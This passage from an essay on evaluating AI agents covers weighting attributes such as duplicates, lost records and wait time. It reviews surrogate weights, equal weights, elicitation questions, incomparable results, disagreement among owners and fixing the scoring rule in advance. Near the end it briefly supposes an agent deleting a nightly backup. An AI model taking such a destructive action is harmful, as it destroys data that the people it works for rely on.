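Ranking the swings is therefore worth the few minutes it takes. It is less clear which formula to use afterwards. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, an influential early comparison, found the rank-order centroid more accurate than the other rank-based formulas. But Danielson and Ekenberg point out that the usual way of drawing true weights favours the centroid, because it is exactly the average of the weights drawn. With six attributes and six options, the centroid scored 84.8% under that procedure and the sum-reciprocal formula scored 83.1%. When they drew each weight independently and then rescaled the set, the centroid scored 80.1% and the sum-reciprocal formula 85.1%.

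*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited in practice. The sum-reciprocal weights were closest on average, and the centroid weights did relatively poorly. The comparison measured distance from the elicited weights, which may themselves be too equal if they came from swing weighting.

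Lakmayer and Danielson also tested a linear-programming rule that judges each option by the permitted weights most favourable to it. Its average hit rates were 33.9%, 15.7%, 11.4% and 8.4% with 3, 6, 9 and 12 options, almost exactly what random choice would achieve. They conclude that linear programming performs poorly, but a programming error seems a more likely explanation. Putting all the weight on the top attribute is one of the cases the rule considers, and doing that alone found the best of six options 47% to 59% of the time. Either way, the result doesn't affect the use of linear programming to check dominance.

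When simplified weights miss the best option, they tend to choose one that is nearly as good. Sarabando and Dias simulated people who gave only rank orders, both for the weights and for the options on each attribute. The average loss was between 0.03 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest was 0.54. Keeping a shortlist reduces the risk of missing the best option. In their earlier simulations, where only the weights were uncertain, the top two options under centroid weights included the true best about 90% of the time, and the top three about 95%.

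An owner who can give rough swing scores should still do so. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated judgements with random errors and found that ratio judgements still beat rank orders in some conditions. The simulated judgements were right on average, so the result does not cover one-sided errors such as anchoring.

### The case for equal weights

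The best-known defence of equal weights comes from research on prediction. In the 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict how a psychology faculty would later rate its graduate students. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for weights estimated by regression and tested on other students, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements.

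Regression weights are unstable in small samples. According to Dawes, a researcher needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before regression weights reliably do better than equal weights, which have no sampling error. Dawes also argues that people are good at choosing the right variables but bad at combining them. So equal weighting works if experts have picked relevant variables and know which direction is better for each.

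A further condition is that the variables should not pull strongly against each other. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, reviews the mathematics, including a lower bound that Einhorn and Hogarth derived in 1975 for the correlation between equally weighted and optimally weighted totals. For two attributes with equal variance and a correlation of r between them, where w is the true weight of one, the correlation is:

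√[ ((1 + r)/2) / (1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)) ]

If r is zero or positive, the result is at least 0.71 whatever the true weights are. If r is zero and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the result is 0.89.

McClelland objects that decisions are rarely like this. Once a person discards every option that is worse than another on all counts, the remaining ones are good in some respects and bad in others, so the attributes correlate negatively. Among eight cars left after such a screening, quality and low cost had a correlation of −0.87. At a correlation of −0.93, with the same true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights explain only about 12% of the variation in the true totals. Putting all the weight on the more valuable attribute would then be better than equal weighting whenever that attribute's true weight exceeds 0.58. A low correlation between the equal-weight totals and the true totals need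 not lead to a much worse choice, since the remaining options may be almost equally good, and McClelland accepts that correlation is not an adequate measure of decision quality.

Runs A and B have this negative pattern, because the run with fewer duplicates lost a customer. The shop also differs from the cases where Dawes found equal weights attractive, which involved predicting an outcome from too little data. The shop's weights express what the owner wants, and the owner is available to ask. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because how much each lost record counts still depends on the range.

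Equal weights make more sense for combining several imperfect measures of the same thing, such as three tests of whether a database is intact. These usually rise and fall together, so the exact weights make little difference.

### Choosing the next question

When the permitted weights leave the result open, the evaluator should ask about something that could settle it. More precision on emails is useless for comparing A with B. Suppose the owner has given only the rank order. The best next question is how many leftover duplicates would be as bad as one lost record:

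- If the answer is below ten, run B is better, because A left ten duplicates and also took longer.
- If the answer is 14 or more, run A is better. Waiting ranks below duplicates, so the extra five minutes cannot be worse than three and a third more duplicates.
- If the answer is in between, the owner also has to compare duplicates with waiting.

An owner who says 20, in line with the original swing scores, has settled the matter with one answer.

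In *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, Bhattacharjya and Kephart automate this kind of questioning. Their program starts with a probability distribution over the person's weights and calculates the chance that each option beats each other option. If the chance is high enough, it prompts the person to confirm or reject that one option is better. The answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the program recalculates. It leaves out attributes on which the remaining options are equal.

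If no pair is that clear, the program proposes an even swap, in which it changes one attribute of an option and the person says what change in another would compensate. In the shop, the owner might say that cutting run A's wait from 15 minutes to ten would be worth accepting two more duplicates. The waits are then equal, so the owner only has to compare 12 duplicates with one lost customer. In computer simulations, learning from earlier answers made the questions fewer and simpler. The method assumes an additive value function, so an evaluator should first test whether the attributes are independent.

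### Reporting that two runs are not comparable

Sometimes the owner has no more time to specify the weights, or cannot specify them further. If some permitted weights favour run A and others favour run B, it is accurate to report the runs as "not comparable" and give the range of the difference. Under the rank order alone, run A could be anywhere from 0.2 better to 0.033 worse than run B.

Two runs whose order depends on the weights are not tied, because a small improvement to one run would break a tie. Suppose run A had left nine duplicates instead of ten. The improved run is better than the original, but run B still scores higher than both under some permitted weights. Giving all three runs the same rank would hide the improvement, which every owner would recognise. A leaderboard can avoid this by listing which agents each agent beats under all permitted weights and leaving the other pairs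 unranked.

If the result is "not comparable" but someone has to choose an agent today, the evaluator can use minimax regret or centroid weights to choose one, as long as they report that the choice came from that rule. The owner may reasonably stop answering questions about the weights and take the agent with the smallest maximum regret if that regret is tiny.

### Disagreement between people

Uncertainty about one person's weights and disagreement between several people can produce the same summary figure. Suppose an evaluator samples weights for ten shop owners who use a benchmark, and run A beats run B in 70% of the pooled samples. Seven owners may clearly prefer A and three clearly prefer B, in which case more interviews would change nothing and those three need their own score. Or every owner may be unsure, with A winning under 70% of each one's permitted weights, in which case further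 questions might bring all ten to the same answer.

Merging people's ranges causes a similar problem. If we give the original owner and the owner with paper files a single range of 10 to 100 for lost records, runs A and B look incomparable, even though each owner is sure which run is better.

The remedy is to analyse each person, or each group with similar views, separately. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) does this when ranking students from three perspectives: egalitarian, extreme and moderate. For each one, it draws 100,000 sets of weights and publishes a separate table of pairwise winning indices. For the shop owners, an evaluator could report how many prefer A under all their permitted weights, how many prefer B, and how many are undecided. If everyone prefers A, the evaluator can rank it first without deciding whose weights should count.

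### Fixing the weights before the results

Sensitivity analysis also makes it easier to cheat, because it shows an evaluator how far a weight has to move to change the winner. An evaluator can also choose between formulas to get a preferred result, since the rank-sum and sum-reciprocal formulas give different winning runs for the same rank order. For any potentially optimal agent, a linear program can find weights that put it first. An evaluator who expected A to win may also bias the result without acting in bad faith, by rechecking the weights only when B comes out ahead.

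Fixing the scoring rule in advance removes most of this freedom. Before the first run, the evaluator should record:

- the attributes, their ranges and their value functions
- the weights, or the permitted set of weights
- whose weights they are, and how the evaluator will treat disagreement
- the rule for averaging over runs and for handling incomparable results.

The permitted set of weights needs the same protection as exact weights, because widening it can change a result from a clear defeat to "not comparable". The interviewer can use invented outcomes, or runs by agents outside the test, to give the owner concrete cases without revealing which agent the answers will help. If someone else holds a dated copy of the rule, outsiders can check that it did not change. That copy can stay private until the test is over if the evaluator fears that developers would tune their agents to the weights.

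A scoring rule set in advance can still be wrong. The results may reveal an outcome the owner forgot to consider, such as an agent deleting the nightly backup, and that outcome should no longer have a weight of zero. The evaluator can publish the original score next to a revised one, explain the change, and apply the new rule to every agent. Because the first results prompted the revision, new runs are a fairer test of it.
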